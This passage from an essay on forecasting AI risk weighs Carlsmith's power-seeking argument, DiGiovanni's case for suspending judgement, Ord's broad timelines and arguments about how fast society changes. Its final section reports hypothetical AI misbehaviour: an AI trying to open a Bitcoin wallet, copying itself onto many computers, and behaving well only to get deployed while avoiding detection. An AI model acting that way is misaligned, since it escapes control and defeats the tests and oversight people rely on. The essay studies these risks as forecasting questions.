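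Carlsmith and the reviewers wrote when people could still reasonably doubt that the AI systems in the first step would be feasible by 2070. If we now treat the first two steps as certain and leave the other answers unchanged, Carlsmith's estimate rises to 10%, and the eight reviewers' estimates range from 1.7% to 63%. The ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest falls from about 108 to 37. So even if progress in capabilities settled the first two steps, most of the disagreement would remain, because it concerns steps that capability tests don't measure.

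Some of these disputes have continued. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for this risk depends on a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to gain power. He examines the leading defences of the thesis and concludes that none establishes a strong enough version. Carlsmith, by contrast, had raised his overall estimate of the risk to above 10% by May 2022, about a year after first publishing the argument.

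### Do more steps make the answer too low?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has warned of a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which splitting a claim into many steps makes it seem improbable. Carlsmith discusses three ways this can happen.

One reason that splitting a forecast into steps can make its probability too low is that people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. If someone splits a claim that is certain to be true into ten steps, gives each step a probability of at most 0.9, and multiplies them, the result will be at most about 0.35.

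People may also fail to imagine what they would believe if the earlier steps had happened. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each of six steps has a probability of 0.9 in a dangerous world and 0.5 in a safe one. At the outset, each step has a probability of 0.7, and 0.7⁶ is 0.12. But if the first five steps happen, the world is probably dangerous, and the sixth has a probability of 0.88. The correct probability for all six is 0.27. A range for each step protects against this mistake only if it contains the right conditional probability. The range of 0.6 to 0.8 does not, and its upper bound for all six steps is only 0.26.

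The third problem is that the conclusion may be true even if some steps are false. For example, AI systems might gain power without the kind of planning Carlsmith described. The product is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. Daniel Kokotajlo's answers to the six questions multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

These biases don't always make people too optimistic about AI. Soares thought survival required many things to go right. If a good future required six successes, each with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, the probability of a bad one would be between 0.74 and 0.95. The same ranges can therefore give a low or a high risk, depending on which outcome we divide into steps.

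Carlsmith replies that using fewer steps can hide how many things must be true for a conclusion to hold. Carlsmith therefore also restated the argument with fewer premises, and in terms of things going well. Comparing the answers from such versions seems a good test of how much the estimate depends on its format.

### Futures that nobody has thought of

A list of steps or outcomes covers only the possibilities its author has thought of. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) asks whether we can say that safety research does more good than harm when there are many futures we haven't imagined.

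Adding a category for "everything else" doesn't help much, because we have little idea what is in it. The possibilities we have thought of may also be a biased sample. For instance, people who like to intervene may more easily think of ways their work could help. We also can't divide the future finely enough to avoid the problem, because the number of categories grows exponentially with the number of features we consider.

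DiGiovanni illustrates this with a model in which the world soon gets locked into one of four outcomes. The research can change the outcomes' probabilities but not how good each one would be.

| Locked-in outcome | Change in probability due to the research | Value of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that have disempowered humans | −0.020 to 0.010 | 0 to 1 |
| Relatively benevolent humans | −0.005 to 0.010 | 0.2 to 2 |
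| Relatively malevolent humans | whatever makes the changes add up to 0 | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Anything else | −0.021 to 0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The expected effect of the research is the sum of each change in probability multiplied by the value of that outcome. Suppose the research lowers the probability of disempowerment by 0.020 and raises the probability of the benevolent outcome by 0.010, the malevolent one by 0.001 and anything else by 0.009. If these outcomes are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, in that order, the total is −0.014 + 0.020 − 0.0002 + 0 = 0.0058, so the research does good. If the benevolent outcome is worth only 0.2, the total is −0.0122, and the research does harm.

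The sign can also change if the research has unintended effects. It might make disempowerment more likely by making AI companies complacent. Or it might prevent disempowerment but increase the risk of some other disaster, such as a war with new weapons. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, the research lowers the probability of disempowerment by 0.002, which is split between the benevolent outcome and "anything else". With that example's values, the research does good only if more than three-eighths of the 0.002 goes to the benevolent outcome.

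Since the total is positive for some choices and negative for others, maximality doesn't rank doing the research against not doing it. DiGiovanni concludes that someone who cares only about the impartial good should suspend judgement.

### How much of this comes from the ranges?

DiGiovanni says the numbers are "pulled out of thin air", and that this is the point, because we have no grounds for more precise ones. But the ranges largely determine the result, because the range for the change in the probability of disempowerment includes both reductions and increases, and the ranges for the values of the disempowered and benevolent outcomes overlap.

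Somewhat narrower ranges would still not determine whether the expected effect is positive or negative. With every quantity at the middle of its range, the expected effect is only 0.0019, so the ranges would have to be about 25 times narrower around the same midpoints for the result to always be positive. There is also no special reason to prefer the midpoints to another simple average, such as the equally weighted average of DiGiovanni's six worked examples, which is −0.0016.

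However, a few judgements about direction would settle the sign of the effect. Suppose we were confident that the research lowers the probability of disempowerment by between 0.005 and 0.020, that all of this probability moves to the benevolent outcome, and that the benevolent outcome is better than disempowerment by between 0.1 and 2. The effect would then be between 0.0005 and 0.04, so we would be sure it was good even though its size was uncertain by a factor of 80.

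Part of the width also comes from DiGiovanni's simplifying assumption that the details of the four outcomes are independent. The model can therefore combine a high value for a future run by AI with a low value for one run by benevolent humans, even though some unknowns, such as how good it is to settle space at all, would affect both values in the same direction. This is like assigning two conservation policies different hazards when the species would face the same hazard under either.

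Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill reach the opposite conclusion in a passage that DiGiovanni quotes. They doubt that any plausible degree of imprecision undermines their argument for longtermism. They think that under every probability distribution in any reasonable credal set, work to reduce AI risk saves more than one life per $100,000 in expectation.

DiGiovanni thinks this greatly understates how easily such work could backfire. But the possibility of backfiring doesn't by itself make the expected effect negative. If the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, research does good on average whenever it is more likely to help than to backfire. The credal set should include a negative expected effect only if it is reasonable to believe that harm is more likely than benefit, or larger. In their passage, Greaves and MacAskill judge that this isn't reasonable. DiGiovanni's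 model shows how much depends on this judgement but doesn't show that it is wrong, and no forecasting record can currently test it.

### Broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that most people should have broad AI timelines, meaning distributions that spread over decades, rather than short or long ones. Well-informed experts disagree about when AI will transform the world, and nobody is in a good position to say which of them is right. Many of them are very uncertain themselves. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own forecast was for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific progress. His interval ran from three years to a hundred, with a median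 of 2038.

Ord concludes that planners should hedge against AI arriving early, when the world would be least prepared. Some people should also start projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. If AI arrives late, different companies and politicians may be in charge, so plans for that case should depend less on current circumstances. He advises against simply picking a convenient date from the credible range or waiting for the uncertainty to go away.

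This argument requires only wide distributions, because an ordinary Bayesian can hedge too. Suppose a project is useful only if transformative AI arrives after January 2037. The probability of that is about 0.24 on Kokotajlo's distribution and slightly over 0.5 on Ord's, ignoring the difference in their definitions. Kokotajlo should choose this project over one with an immediate benefit only if its benefit in that case would be about four times as large. For Ord, about twice as large is enough.

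If the long project is worth three times as much, someone whose credal set contains both distributions cannot rank the two projects. Ord suggests that mixing the distributions of several experts is a reasonable option. An equal mixture of these two gives a probability of about 0.38, which makes the long project better. A set matters here only to someone who thinks there are no grounds for any particular mixture. Forecasters also get some feedback on timelines, because every year without transformative AI rules out the earliest dates, and test results show how fast AI is improving.

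### How fast can society change?

Forecasters underestimated AI's capabilities but were right that the economy would not yet change much. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect this pattern to continue. They think AI will keep improving quickly and will transform society, but at a pace set mostly by how fast people and organizations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They want to study whether trials could become faster, and do not treat this bottleneck as permanent.

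Kapoor and colleagues build on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. The newer essay takes seriously the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. Kapoor and colleagues think the gap is growing between AI's abilities on tasks with easily checked answers and its abilities on open-ended tasks. When they asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat such tests regularly, which would provide some of the feedback that forecasts of self-improvement lack.

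They also recommend making society more resilient, so that people can manage AI risks even when alignment fails. This recommendation does not require sets of probabilities, because resilience may be worth having whether AI progresses quickly or slowly, just as reducing the species' hazard helped whatever the hazard was. If so, a Bayesian with any prior over the speed of progress could agree.

The claim about bottlenecks is harder to support beyond the present. People whom Kapoor and colleagues call technological determinists think superintelligence would remove the bottlenecks. The economic record so far favours Kapoor and colleagues, but superintelligence did not exist in that period. Someone who finds no basis for weighing the two views needs a set of probabilities for how fast society would change after superintelligence arrives, though not for the next year or two.

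### Which changes could people undo?

Some aspects of AI's future resemble the treaty, which can lapse and return. The lead in AI may shift between companies or countries, and governments can adopt and repeal regulations. If such changes keep happening in both directions, uncertainty should level off as forecasts extend further ahead, and today's situation should matter less to them. Capabilities and revenue behave more like a growing economy, because each year's gains add to those of earlier years. Slight uncertainty about their growth rates therefore leads to very different long-term forecasts unless new results keep correcting the estimated rates.

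Human extinction is an absorbing state. Disempowerment and locked-in values would be too if they were permanent, but whether they would be is disputed. Thorstad, reviewing Carlsmith's argument, doubted that disempowerment would last. If power could change hands again, the effects of early decisions would fade, and safety research would matter less for the very distant future than DiGiovanni's model implies.

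A failure of an AI system can belong to either group. Carlsmith gives the example of a laboratory that notices its AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. An AI that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be much harder to stop. Even if people can correct almost every failure, the chance of at least one permanent failure may become large over many incidents. Suppose that in each month of a serious incident, people regain control with a probability between 0.2 and 0.5 and lose it permanently with a probability between 0.001 and 0.01. A single incident then ends in permanent loss with a probability between 0.002 and 0.048. After twenty such incidents, the probability of at least one permanent loss is between 4% and 62%.

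Incidents that people correct could be informative, because they would show how well current safety methods work. Carlsmith calls them warning shots, but thinks they may become rarer as AI systems get better at predicting which misbehaviour people would detect. A system that behaves well because it shares our aims could pass the same tests as one that behaves well only to get deployed. If both are equally likely to pass, the results don't change the probability that the system is safe, however many tests developers run.
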